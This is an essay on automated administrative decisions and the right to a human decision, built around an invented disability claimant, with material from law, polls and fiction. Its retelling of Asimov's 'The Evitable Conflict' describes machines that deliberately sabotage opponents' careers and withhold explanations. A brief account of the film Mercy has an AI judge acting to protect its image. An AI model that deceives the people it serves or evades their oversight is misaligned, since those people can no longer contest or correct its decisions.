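# Human discretion and the right to resist automated decisions about individuals

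## What an automated decision about a person is, and what discretion is

An automated decision about an individual is one that a computer system makes, or that closely follows the system's output. Tax offices, benefit agencies, lenders, employers, hospitals and courts that set bail all rely on such decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) argues that systems that learn from past records are feasible where an institution makes many decisions and has enough history to predict from. Welfare, hiring and bail meet these conditions, but many of the matters that courts now settle by trial do not.

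The decision subject is the person the decision is about. People disagree about what the institution owes that person. Some think a human must decide. Others want the decision to be accurate, whether a human or a machine makes it. Others want the institution to give reasons and a way to challenge the result, and still others think the person should be free to refuse an automated decision.

### One claim, from data to letter

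Anna Reyes is an invented claimant in an invented country. She is 54 and packed boxes in a warehouse for twenty years. She has a joint disease that leaves her unable to grip or stand for long about three days a week. She applies online for a disability benefit, which the law grants to anyone whose condition "substantially limits" the capacity to work.

The online form collects the data. One question is how far she can walk, and from four options she ticks "more than 200 metres", which is true on a good day. The software adds her past earnings from the tax office and her appointments from the health service. She saw her doctor only twice that year, because the doctor had nothing more to try. She also uploads a letter from the doctor, which the software stores but does not use. At this stage, an official could telephone and ask about the bad days, or a clerk could read the letter. Long before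 that, whoever designed the form could have added a question about conditions that come and go.

The software then compares Reyes's entries with 200,000 old claims and computes a score of 0.38, an estimate that officials granted about 38 in every 100 past claims like hers. The score therefore describes what officials used to do, not whether Reyes can work. The agency's analysts chose past grants as the target, the outcome that the score predicts, because the archive contained them. They could have chosen how often a tribunal upheld such claims, or how many such claimants had a job two years later, and she might then have scored higher or lower. An official could also check which entries lowered her score, but nobody does.

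A score leads to a decision only once someone sets a threshold. Here the software pays claims that score 0.70 or more, refuses those below 0.40 and passes the rest to an official. A manager chose 0.40 based on how many files the staff could read in a year. At 0.35, another 9,000 files would have gone to officials, including the claimant's. The manager could change the lower threshold or have someone check the files that score just below it.

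The software then prints a letter with a one-sentence explanation that Reyes "does not meet the medical criteria". The letter goes out the same night without anyone reading it, though someone could have. An official will open her file only if she asks for reconsideration within thirty days.

The process is fully automated up to the letter. Suppose instead that the agency had shown an official the same 0.38 on a screen, with the word "refuse" beside it, and waited for a signature. The software would then have produced a recommendation. The official would be a human in the loop, a person who must approve the output or can alter it before it takes effect, and a decision to pay Reyes anyway would be an override. In human review, a person with the power to change a decision reconsiders it after it has been made. Review can follow a recommendation or a fully automated refusal, so an agency can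 offer it without involving a human before the letter. With a human in the loop, somebody has Reyes's file open whether or not she does anything, though that person may not look closely because people tend to follow a system's output, which researchers call automation bias. If the agency offers only review, she has to know that she can ask for it, and ask in time.

Large agencies use these arrangements side by side. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in the Netherlands, computers decided 77% of child-benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens filed each year. Civil servants handled the rest, but did not choose which cases they received. Software flagged tax returns that matched a list of fraud-risk rules. Child-benefit claims went to a civil servant when the system marked a possible fraud, or when the family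 had ties abroad and the databases lacked the facts. A claimant in unusual hardship would therefore not have come to a civil servant's attention if their data were complete and raised no suspicion of fraud.

### Rules, scores and language models

The Dutch child-benefit system runs on hand-written rules. Staff translate the law into conditions, such as changing the amount when a child turns 6 or 12. This works well for statutes that already have an if/then structure, but Bovens and Zouridis (2002) point out in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that it works badly for statutes that only list the interests an official must weigh. Anyone who can find a hand-written rule can read it and check it against the law, but finding it may be difficult. Zouridis and colleagues found that even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the process in the two Dutch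 systems, which had been added to over many years.

Reyes's 0.38 is a statistical score. A machine-learning program searched the old claims for the combination of entries that best reproduced the officials' decisions, so no person wrote the conditions behind the score, and any habits or mistakes the officials had went into it. The output is an estimated probability, so a statistical system needs a threshold, while a system of if/then rules often does not.

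A language model, which learns from very large amounts of text to produce text, could summarise the doctor's letter for an official, recommend an outcome in her case or draft the refusal. It can also give an answer on whether a condition "substantially limits" someone's capacity to work before anyone has turned that phrase into conditions or a number. This extends automation to statutes that were hard to translate into hand-written rules. The instructions that staff write for the model then partly settle how the phrase is applied, as a threshold did before. A refusal can also come with fluent reasons that don't accurately explain what produced it.

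### Discretion, and where it goes

Discretion is a decision-maker's freedom to choose among lawful outcomes in light of the particular case. "The Model of Rules", a 1967 essay by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, distinguishes a weak sense of the word from a strong one. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has discretion in the weak sense. The order binds him, but he cannot apply it mechanically, because he has to judge who is most experienced and may get it wrong. (Dworkin also called discretion weak where nobody can reverse an official's decision.) If the order is to take any five men, the sergeant has strong discretion, because his superior has set no standard for choosing them. People may still criticize his choice as foolish or unfair, but not as disobedient.

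An official handling Reyes's file would have weak discretion. "Substantially limits" is a binding standard, there is a correct answer to whether three bad days a week meets it, and a tribunal can correct an official who gets it wrong. If the law also let the office make a hardship payment to anyone it saw fit, the office would have strong discretion, and a disappointed claimant would have far fewer grounds for appeal.

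Legal theory of this kind starts from what the rules permit, whereas the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) starts from the daily work of front-line officials. Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make public policy case by case, because citizens experience policy through these workers' routines and shortcuts. Adding rules does not remove this discretion. Welfare regulations, for example, were so long and changed so often that staff could enforce them only selectively. Discretion also persists because many situations are too complicated for a fixed procedure, and because the public wants officials to be compassionate as well as impartial.

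Lipsky described the officials' failings too. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, adopted a rule that offered applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees disliked the rule and wanted to keep favouring elderly white tenants, their traditional clientele. They coached preferred applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, and they could favour an applicant by finding that person's file while others stayed lost. Caseloads also forced officials trained to respond to individuals to process people in batches and by type. Defenders of human judgement have to accept that, on this evidence, a human decision does not guarantee individual attention.

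Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared "to abandon decisions about people and discretionary intervention to machines and programmed formats". Some Dutch agencies were already moving in that direction, and Bovens and Zouridis followed two of them over several decades. Officials at the student-grants department once knew many applicants personally. They estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts, and they gave women less than men because women could supposedly sew their own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for university without help. In the mid-1960s the department began using computers to store records and print letters. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new statute in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided.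 A person assessed an application only if the student lodged an objection.

Traffic fines changed faster. Before 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine for a driver who proved that a road sign had been missing. Afterwards a camera photographed the number plate, a computer issued the fine, and the fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit was the same whatever the circumstances. Bovens and Zouridis call the old kind of agency a street-level bureaucracy. They call an agency a screen-level bureaucracy if its officials work through a computer, and a system-level bureaucracy if no official handles routine cases.

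They did not conclude that discretion had disappeared. The people who turn a statute into software must decide what its vague terms mean, which data count and which systems exchange records, and those choices shape the outcome as the clerk's choices once did. The designers of the student-finance system built one reading of the law on travel expenses into its algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. A misreading built into software wrongs every applicant it covers, whereas a clerk's misreading wrongs one applicant at a time.

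The same holds for Reyes. An official might have asked whether three bad days a week are enough, but the form's designer had in effect already answered by leaving no place to mention them. The analysts chose what her score would measure, and the manager chose how low a score must be before the agency stops looking. In Dworkin's terms, the designer had weak discretion, since the designer was also bound by the standard "substantially limits" and a tribunal could find the form inadequate. The manager's discretion in choosing 0.40 was closer to strong, because the statute sets no such number and the manager based it on staffing. Automation moved the discretion in her case to the people who set the data, the target and the threshold, who exercised it before she applied and will never see her file.

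How much discretion moves from officials to engineers depends on the agency. Zouridis and colleagues discuss 2007 research by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that officials in automated agencies kept room for interpretation and that the technology mostly hid it. Staff can also still influence the result through the data they enter. Formal authority stays with ministers and senior managers, who must approve what engineers propose. The claim that discretion moves is therefore strongest for systems like the speeding camera, where no official comes between the event and the fine, and weaker where an employee interprets facts before entering them. Bovens and Zouridis saw a real gain in legality when a computer decided student grants, because officials no longer made deductions for sewing or looked out of the window for a car. They worried instead about rigidity, which they proposed to reduce with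 hardship clauses that let citizens point to circumstances the software leaves out.

In 2026 the Australian government introduced a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. Among other changes, the bill permitted automated administrative decisions within the scheme, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). The Australian Department of Health's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) described the purpose as administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. It also announced an amendment requiring the scheme's agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The power in the bill as proposed was wider, and a news digest, Feedbagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion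 of automated government decision-making*, quotes it as covering decisions that involve discretion or evaluative judgement. Parliament passed the bill in August, amid a dispute over automation reported in Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026). Processing a payment mostly means applying rules, but a power to automate discretion would also cover questions such as whether Reyes's three bad days are enough.

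### Three forms of the right

A right to a human decision is a person's claim that a human must decide, or be available to decide, a matter about them. *The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms of this right that governments and scholars have proposed.

The mildest of these is a right to appeal to a human. After the refusal is sent, Reyes may take it to an official who can read the doctor's letter and reverse the decision. The 0.40 threshold still applies to everyone who does not appeal. They may be the great majority, since few Dutch drivers took their automated fines to the prosecutor.

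A right to opt out applies earlier, letting Reyes ask for an official to decide her claim before she knew how the software would score it. Bhorat (2023), in *Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI*, largely understands freedom from automation this way, as having alternatives and some leverage. Such a right is only as good as the alternative, and an official with a two-year queue would be a poor one. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for software developers, includes a choice of human contact over a robot but lets competing legitimate grounds override it.

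The third form bars machines from some decisions altogether. A legislature might forbid agencies to use software to refuse disability claims. Reyes would then get an official even if she preferred the software, and so would every claimant who never thought to ask for one. But an official with the same four-box form and the same pile of files may well sort claimants by type, as Lipsky's welfare workers did, instead of attending to each case.

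Some version of the right to resist automated decisions has wide official support. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the right's endorsers, and finds that the endorsers govern most of the world's population. Many of the endorsements are in ethics guidelines, which a person whose claim has been refused can seldom enforce.

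People wrote Reyes's form, chose the target and set the threshold, so in one sense humans decided her claim. Huq concludes from this kind of human involvement that a claim to a human decision is better understood as a claim about when a human takes part than about whether one does. The wording of a right therefore matters. A right against decisions based *solely* on automated processing would cover the letter that went out overnight, but it might not help her if an official had glanced at the word "refuse" and signed. *Data Justice in Practice* lists that right and a separate right to have a person review any decision that an AI system made or informed. The second right would cover her in both situations.

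## How fiction and public debate portray the loss of human judgement

Stories about people at the mercy of an impersonal decision are older than the computer. E. M. Forster published one in 1909, and Franz Kafka wrote another during the First World War. Later writers have made several different complaints, and an official who answered the telephone would have saved only some of their characters.

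### No one to reach, and no reasons

In Kafka's novel *The Trial* (1925), officials appear in Josef K.'s room one morning and tell him that he is under arrest. They don't know the charge, and they leave without taking him anywhere. K. spends the rest of the book trying to find out what he has done and who could acquit him. The court keeps a file on him that he may not read. The judges' portrait painter tells him that the file circulates endlessly between higher and lower courts, and that some judge may one day pick it up and begin the case again. K. never gets the chance to answer the accusation, because nobody tells him what it is, and in the end two men take him away and kill him.

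In Kafka's *The Trial*, K. deals with guards, lawyers and a priest, some of whom talk to him at length, but none of them can or will change anything. Only people handle his case, so a right to a human decision would give him nothing new. His complaint is about bureaucracy, and it applies to computers to the extent that they make bureaucracy worse.

Gordon R. Dickson's short story "Computers Don't Argue" (1965), told entirely in letters, follows a dispute over a $4.98 book. Walter Child returns a damaged copy of Kipling's *Kim* to his book club, which sends him Stevenson's *Kidnapped* instead and keeps billing him. A collection agency pursues the debt, and a court gives judgment against him for $15.66. The amount and the statute number are then swapped on a punch card, so the system processes 1566 as a criminal statute. No such statute exists, and the system substitutes 1567, which is kidnapping.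 Child is accused of abducting a boy called Robert Louis Stevenson, and an inquiry finds that Stevenson is dead. The judge has only the computerized record to go on and sentences Child to death. The governor signs a pardon, but a wrong routing number delays it until after the execution.

People handle Child's file at almost every stage. The judge is a human in the loop but has nothing to check the output against. Child's lawyer and the governor both believe him, but nobody with the power to stop the process checks in time whether the record is accurate.

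Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake* (2016) shows little automation beyond a website. Daniel is a joiner in Newcastle whose doctor has told him not to work after a heart attack. An assessor asks whether he can walk fifty metres and raise his arms. He keeps trying to talk about his heart, but the questions have no place for it, much as Anna Reyes's form had no place for her bad days. The benefits department finds him fit for work, and he has to wait for a "decision maker" to telephone before he can appeal. Meanwhile he must claim a jobseeker's benefit through an online form, though he has never used a computer, and apply for jobs he cannot take. Only one official, a job-centre employee, uses some discretion. She helps him with the form, and her manager reprimands her for it. Daniel dies at the tribunal, just before the hearing that his adviser expects him to win.

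### Why Kafka and not Orwell

Journalists, politicians and judges who worried about computer databases usually compared them to the surveillance of everyone by a totalitarian state in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In *Privacy and Power*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2001) argued that this was the wrong comparison. The harm in Orwell's novel comes from surveillance, which makes people censor themselves and fear exposure. But most of the information in databases, such as income, occupation, marital status and hobbies, is not embarrassing, so surveillance alone does not easily explain what is wrong with collecting it.

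Solove argued that the harm comes from how organisations use a person's file. They use it to decide about a loan, a job or a licence without giving the person a say, and the file leaves out the reasons behind the facts. The record of someone arrested for civil disobedience in the 1960s looks the same as a vandal's. Nobody has to intend the harm. Orwell's rulers want obedience, whereas Kafka's court hardly cares about K. Solove saw the danger in thoughtless decisions by low-level officials, standardized policies and rigid routines. This describes Reyes's refusal well, since nobody at the agency wished her ill and her doctor's letter sat in storage.

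The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had objected to drawing political lessons from novels at all. Solove answered that a metaphor is useful for what it makes people notice, even where it exaggerates. He also accepted that surveillance inhibits people, so Orwell still describes part of the problem. For decisions about individuals, though, Kafka describes much more of it. Reyes, for example, might have been better off if the agency had known more about her, and it would not have helped her if the agency had known less.

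Solove later returned to Kafka with another law professor, Woodrow Hartzog, and drew a gloomier lesson. K. hurries to reach his first interrogation by nine o'clock although nobody has given him a time. In a parable within the novel, a man waits until he dies for permission to walk through a gate that the doorkeeper does nothing to block. In *Kafka in the Age of AI*, Solove and Hartzog (2024) conclude that people given control over their data will readily give up that control, and that the law should restrain organisations directly. The individual rights they doubt include the European right not to be subject to automated decisions.

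Their evidence about real people comes largely from privacy choices, such as clicking "accept" on a website, where reading the terms is tedious and the harm is remote. A woman who has lost her disability claim has a much stronger motive to act than someone dismissing a cookie notice. The point is still a reason against rights that apply only when someone asks, because Reyes, like K., might take the agency's authority for granted and not ask.

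### Judgement by prediction

In Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report" (1956), the police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed, relying on three "precogs" who see the future. John Anderton, who runs the programme, admits that his prisoners have broken no law. Then the precogs name him as the future killer of a man he has never met. He discovers that the precogs disagreed, and eventually learns why. The first foresaw the murder. The second took into account that Anderton would read that prediction and decide against killing. The third took into account what he would learn after that, and foresaw the murder again. Anderton kills the man to protect the programme's reputation, and goes into exile.

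The prisoners in Dick's story lose the chance to change their minds. The plot also shows a problem that real institutions face. Anyone who wants reasons for a decision would demand to know what the system predicted about them, but a person who hears a prediction can act on it and may make it false.

In *The Dream Hotel by Laila Lalami*, the critic Gary K. Wolfe (2025) wonders whether algorithms have taken over the role that psychic powers used to play in stories like Lalami's. Her novel follows Sara Hussein, a museum archivist in Los Angeles with a brain implant that helps her sleep and also records her dreams. Officials stop her at the airport on her way home from London because her risk score is too high. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Dream Hotel*, they say the data predict that she will murder her husband, and they hold her "for observation" for nearly a year. KPBS's *AI eavesdrops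 on your sleep in this nightmarish 'Dream Hotel'* (2025) reports that the scoring formula is secret and that she has no release date. Showing anger would make her situation worse.

In *The Dream Hotel* (Lalami, 2025), Sara lies on her cot wondering how to prove herself innocent of violence she is supposedly planning. Kafka's K. could not defend himself because he didn't know the charge. Sara knows hers, but she can't produce an alibi or a witness for something that hasn't happened. The comparison with Orwell fits her case better than Reyes's, because the state has been watching her sleep.

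Both plots depend on detention, which makes any error intolerable, and Dick's precogs predict far more accurately than any real score. Reyes's score of 0.38 could be exactly right for a group of 100 similar claimants and still not show whether she was one of the 38.

### Losing the ability to judge

Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is about people who no longer notice bad decisions. Everyone lives alone in an underground cell, where the Machine supplies air, food and music. Kuno, the rebellious son of a woman called Vashti, escapes to the surface through a ventilation shaft, but the Machine's Mending Apparatus drags him back. LitCharts' *The Machine Stops* explains that he then faces "Homelessness", or exposure on the surface without protective equipment.

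Later the Machine begins to fail. In HiLobrow's reprint, *The Machine Stops (9)* (2015), Vashti complains about gasping sighs in her music, and the Committee of the Mending Apparatus promises to fix the problem shortly. Other people complain and get similar answers. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster’s ‘The Machine Stops’* (2021) describes how they then get used to smelly bath water and imperfect poetry. According to Aberystwyth University's account of the story, nobody by then has the skill to repair the Machine. In HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops (10)* (2015), it stops altogether, and the silence alone kills thousands.

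In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", citizens can complain about faults in the music the Machine plays, and for a while they do. Eventually they lose their sense of how the music should sound and can no longer tell that it is wrong. Contesting an automated decision depends on having such a standard as much as on a form or a deadline, because somebody has to recognise an error and somebody else has to know how to correct it.

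In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), machines have taken over most work, and test scores recorded on punch cards determine what each person may do. Those who score too low can join the army or a public-works corps. Bud Calhoun, a gifted inventor, loses his job when he builds a device that can do it. His friend Paul Proteus suggests a post in design, but Bud replies that the tests have shown he has no aptitude for it. He believes the tests even though his own inventions are strong evidence against them. Proteus later joins a revolt that smashes the machines, then finds people happily repairing them in the wreckage. Vonnegut's characters miss useful work more than they miss fair decisions, and they enjoy tinkering with the machines that took that work from them.

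### A machine on the bench

In the film *Mercy*, released in January 2026, an AI called Judge Maddox serves as the judge. According to Michigan Public (2026), the film is set in Los Angeles in 2029, where a detective named Raven wakes up shackled to a chair that will kill him if he is found guilty. The system puts the probability that he murdered his wife at 97.5%, and to survive he must bring it down to 92% within 90 minutes. Loud and Clear Reviews' *Mercy (2026) Movie Review* adds that the court has no lawyers, no jury and no appeals.

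Raven has lost the presumption of innocence, yet he is in some ways better placed than K. He knows the charge, can see how each piece of evidence changes the number, and can search the city's cameras and phones, which he uses to clear himself. Maddox wrongly convicted another man, the first whom the court executed, because a police officer had hidden a phone that supported his alibi. She wanted the first verdict by an AI judge to look right.

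The Spanish film *Artificial Justice* (2024) begins with software that only advises judges. The government calls a referendum on replacing the judges with the software, promising to take politics out of the courts. A judge who joins the project uncovers a conspiracy to control the country through the system. Conspirators would find it harder to control a human judiciary, because they would have to win over many judges separately.

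### When the machines judge better

Isaac Asimov imagined machines that would govern better than people. In "Evidence" (1946), opponents of the politician Stephen Byerley accuse him of being a robot. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, thinks a robot would make the best possible official because its built-in laws would make it incapable of tyranny, corruption or prejudice. Byerley leads the world government in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, when supercomputers called the Machines run the economy. They have eliminated famine, waste and unemployment, as Deseret News (2026) recounts.

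Then small errors appear. People lose their jobs because of bad information from the Machines, and when Byerley asks for the cause, he is told "The matter admits of no explanation" (quoted in Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*). Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. According to COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*, she explains that the Machines are easing members of an anti-Machine society out of positions of power because humanity would suffer if the society succeeded.

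Someone who cares only about results should accept this arrangement, since everyone is fed and the Machines harm a few people slightly. But those few are in K.'s position, because they have lost their posts for a reason that nobody will give them, and they could not contest it even if they knew it. Even in the most favourable case that Asimov could construct, good outcomes did not ensure that people were given reasons for the decisions that harmed them.

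### Slogans and campaigns

In Britain the catchphrase for this complaint is "computer says no", from the television comedy *Little Britain*. A bored bank clerk types in a customer's request, looks at the screen and gives that answer. The sketch mocks the clerk, a human in the loop whom the customer can easily reach but who adds nothing to the decision. British students who protested against computer-adjusted exam grades in 2020 blamed "the algorithm", although officials had chosen it.

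A second slogan, "A computer can never be held accountable", circulates in a photograph of a page from IBM training material of 1979. The slogan is followed by the conclusion that a computer must never make a management decision. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) traced the image to a tweet from February 2017. The page's owner said that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019, and IBM's archivist searched for the presentation but could not find it. The page is therefore better evidence of what people worry about now than of IBM's policy in 1979.

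The slogan's conclusion follows only if nobody else answers for what the computer does. In Reyes's case, a manager chose the 0.40 threshold, and a minister or a court could call that manager to account. The slogan is persuasive where an institution treats the software as the decision-maker and no employee will defend the result.

Recent campaigns have focused on helping customers reach a person. In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, the consumer advocate Christopher Elliott (2026) describes how Amy Pollick contacted PayPal after hackers emptied her account. Four times, a chatbot offered to connect her to a human, she typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer. Elliott objects that new American state laws on human review cover decisions about matters such as credit, housing and health care, and so do nothing for a customer who has lost $125. In August 2024 the White House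 promised a federal rule letting customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but the responsible agency never proposed one.

Asking to reach a human is a weaker demand than asking for human review. An agent who can only read out what is on the screen would leave Pollick no better off than the customers in *Little Britain*, so Elliott asks for review as well. Some campaigners are also concerned about jobs. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which two US senators introduced in 2025, would let callers ask for a human agent based in the United States.

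In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, written when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, the political theorist Ziyaad Bhorat argues more broadly for protecting people's ability to work, to know where the things they consume come from, and to decide for themselves. He recalls that the South African retailer Pick n Pay dropped a trial of self-checkout machines in 2016 after a union federation threatened a boycott. Much like Forster, he argues that people learn to deliberate by doing it, so a society that automates moral and political choices will produce worse citizens. This is a reason to keep some decisions in human hands even if machines make them well. It applies more readily to voters and officials than to Reyes, who would not have decided her own claim whether or not a machine was used.

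### What people tell pollsters

Polls find strong opposition to machines making final decisions, and much less to machines helping people make them. The Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults in December 2022 for *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023). It found that 71% opposed employers using AI to make final hiring decisions, while 7% were in favour. For reviewing job applications, 41% were opposed and 28% in favour. In the same survey, 66% said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions.

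When Pew asked the same people how AI would compare with humans at evaluating all job applicants in the same way, 47% expected it to do better and 15% worse. Many respondents therefore seem to want something from an employer besides equal treatment.

For *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 4,000 British adults in late 2022 and asked what would make them more comfortable with the technology. Fifty-nine per cent chose clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision, and 62% chose laws and regulations. Respondents could choose several items from a list, so they didn't have to give up another option to choose appeal.

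Forster's worry appears in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a Pew survey of 5,023 adults conducted in June 2025. In the survey, 53% expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 16% expected AI to improve it.

None of these questions mentioned a drawback to human decisions, such as a longer wait or a less consistent official, so the answers show what people prefer when no drawback is stated. Controlled experiments are better suited to finding out how large a drawback people would accept to have a human decide.

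### Do the stories shape opinion?

There is only thin evidence that fiction shapes people's attitudes to machines. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons and found more opposition among those who had watched more films about frightening armed machines. This correlation may arise because people who already distrust such machines seek out the films. In an experiment reported in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015) found that participants who read a short story before meeting a humanlike robot thought it less eerie than those who read a leaflet or nothing, so fiction can also make people more comfortable with machines.

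Neither study concerned a loan, a benefit or a trial. Nobody has shown that *The Trial* or *Mercy* changes what people think an agency owes them, and real experiences may instead shape the fiction. Loach and his screenwriter talked to benefit claimants and job-centre staff before they made *I, Daniel Blake*, and Lalami began her novel after her phone gave her, unprompted, the travel time to her yoga class.

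## The view that people are owed a human decision

Pew's figures on hiring imply that some Americans expected AI to treat applicants more evenly than people do and still did not want it to make the final decision. These respondents may be inconsistent, but several philosophers and lawyers think a human decision has value of its own, so a person loses something when a machine decides, even if it decides just as well.

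The international lawyer Yuval Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, gives two sets of reasons for a right to a human decision. The first is that automated decisions can be arbitrary, biased, unreliable and hard to explain, and it may be unclear who is accountable for them. The second concerns what happens to people when no human takes part in judging them. Officials have most of the faults in the first set too, and better engineering could fix some of them in machines. A right based only on these faults would lapse as machines improved, so defenders of the right have looked for reasons that would apply even to a flawless machine.

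### Recognition as a person

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in "The Concept and the Rule of Law" (2008) that a court must listen to a person before applying a law to her because, unlike a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, she has a view of her own situation and can explain it. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), he describes dignity as a high rank that societies once reserved for nobles and that modern law gives to everyone, so on his account a benefit claimant is entitled to the kind of hearing a noble could once expect.

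Waldron was writing about courts. Applying his account against automated decisions requires two further premises, that only a being that can recognise someone as a person can give her a hearing, and that software cannot do this. If both are true, an automated decision about Anna Reyes would be made without anyone having considered her.

Shany, in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, argues that people are owed a human decision because algorithms deal with their "data shadows" rather than with whole persons. Shany also argues that whoever decides another person's fate stands above that person, so giving such decisions to machines may imply, at least to some people, that machines rank above humans. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, similarly read the European Union's data protection law as placing human dignity above machines and economic efficiency. They take their motto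 from the constitution of the German city of Bremen, which puts the human being higher than technology and the machine.

The argument about rank is weak. A driver who stops at a red light does not accept the light as a superior, and the power over Reyes belongs to the agency, whose managers chose the software and can switch it off. Recognition is a better basis for the view, but many officials, like the assessor in *I, Daniel Blake*, do not recognise the people they deal with. A defender of human decisions can reply that the assessor could have listened and had a duty to, so Daniel has a complaint against a person as well as against the rules. That explains why an inattentive official wrongs people, but it gives Reyes little reason to prefer such an official to the software.

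Some people would also rather describe their illness to a machine than to a stranger, and Shany accepts that many might prefer automated decisions. The argument from dignity is therefore stronger for letting people choose a human decision-maker than for forcing one on them.

### A new human right, or better use of the old ones

Shany's white paper proposes an international bill of seven rights, the sixth of which includes a right to a human decision. The right would cover decisions with serious consequences, such as those about immigration status, welfare, jobs, credit and medical treatment, but not the content of a social media feed. It would also cover recommendations that officials routinely follow, so an agency could not avoid it by having someone sign off on a recommendation to refuse. Governments could limit the right by law where necessary and proportionate, for example when calculating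 tax or issuing parking tickets.

An agency could satisfy the right through effective human oversight, or through an appeal to a person who can meaningfully reconsider the decision. The overnight refusal Reyes received would then be acceptable as long as the reconsideration she could request within thirty days was genuine. This requires less than the argument from dignity suggests, because if a machine's decision humiliates her, an appeal comes too late to prevent it. The proposal makes more sense as a guarantee that a human will consider her case if she asks.

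Many laws and declarations already contain some version of the right, but that does not show that the reasons for it are good. Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* describes how supporters of new human rights usually gain acceptance for them by making a moral case, identifying a practical problem and pointing to broad political support. According to the abstract of his talk *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023), Shany mostly examines how people have justified this right so far and does not propose a new theory of how to justify human rights.

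The legal scholars Elena Abrusci and Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott think that existing law mostly needs better enforcement, through stronger procedures for putting it into effect. Writing for Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, they see merit in new laws on AI but call the need for new substantive rules "questionable at best, and distracting at worst". In *AI*, an article for general readers, they describe racial bias and misinformation as old human failings that the technology amplifies.

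Their reply fits Reyes's case well. A form with no place to report a condition that comes and goes may discriminate against disabled people. A court could order the agency to change the form without asking whether a human or a machine read her answers.

Shany (2025) argues in *How far can you go?* that there are limits to how far judges can stretch old treaties. Courts have already interpreted the right to privacy in the home to include protection against air pollution, and some lawyers would have privacy include a right to a human decision too. Shany worries that a right without boundaries has no real meaning. The white paper adds that existing law hardly covers the complaint that AI systems are not human. Human rights law bans inhuman treatment, but that ban developed alongside the prohibition of torture, and lawyers have not yet used it to support a right to treatment by humans.

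The dispute depends on whether an agency's automated decision can still wrong someone when it is accurate, non-discriminatory and made for stated reasons, with a remedy for mistakes. If it can't, Abrusci and Mackenzie-Gray Scott are right that existing rights are enough. A new right is necessary only if being judged by a machine is a wrong in itself.

### A judge who could stand in the dock

The American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people are owed a human decision. In "Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" (2019), they propose that a judge should be able to change places with the person judged. Frank Pasquale reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, and quoted their demand that those who exercise judgement be "vulnerable, reciprocally, to its processes and effects".

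The argument is that citizens in a democracy impose laws on themselves and share responsibility for applying them. The judge and the defendant could have been in each other's place, so both can regard the process as their own. A machine cannot go to prison or lose its income, so it can never be a party to this arrangement, however well it decides.

Judges who could change places with the defendant may also take more care, because they understand what a sentence would mean. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument does not depend on better decisions. They give the example of a jury that reaches the same verdict an official would have reached, and argue that there is still value in its members having responded to the defendant as fellow humans.

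The argument requires only that the same law apply to the person deciding and the person being judged. It is not refuted by the fact that few judges will ever be tried for a crime, or that an official with a secure job and healthy hands is unlikely to need Reyes's benefit. Asylum is a harder case, because states do not grant asylum to their own citizens, so a citizen who decides asylum claims can never make one to the same office. Unless all such decisions are illegitimate, something other than the chance of changing places must be able to make a judgement fair.

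Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that democracy needs role reversal when judges are human but doubts that the requirement applies to machines. Role reversal serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such end might be to stop powerful people from imposing burdens they will never bear. An AI judge would have no privileges to protect, and the legislators who authorised it would have to live under its rulings.

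Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. They trace the idea back to Greek and Roman philosophy.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

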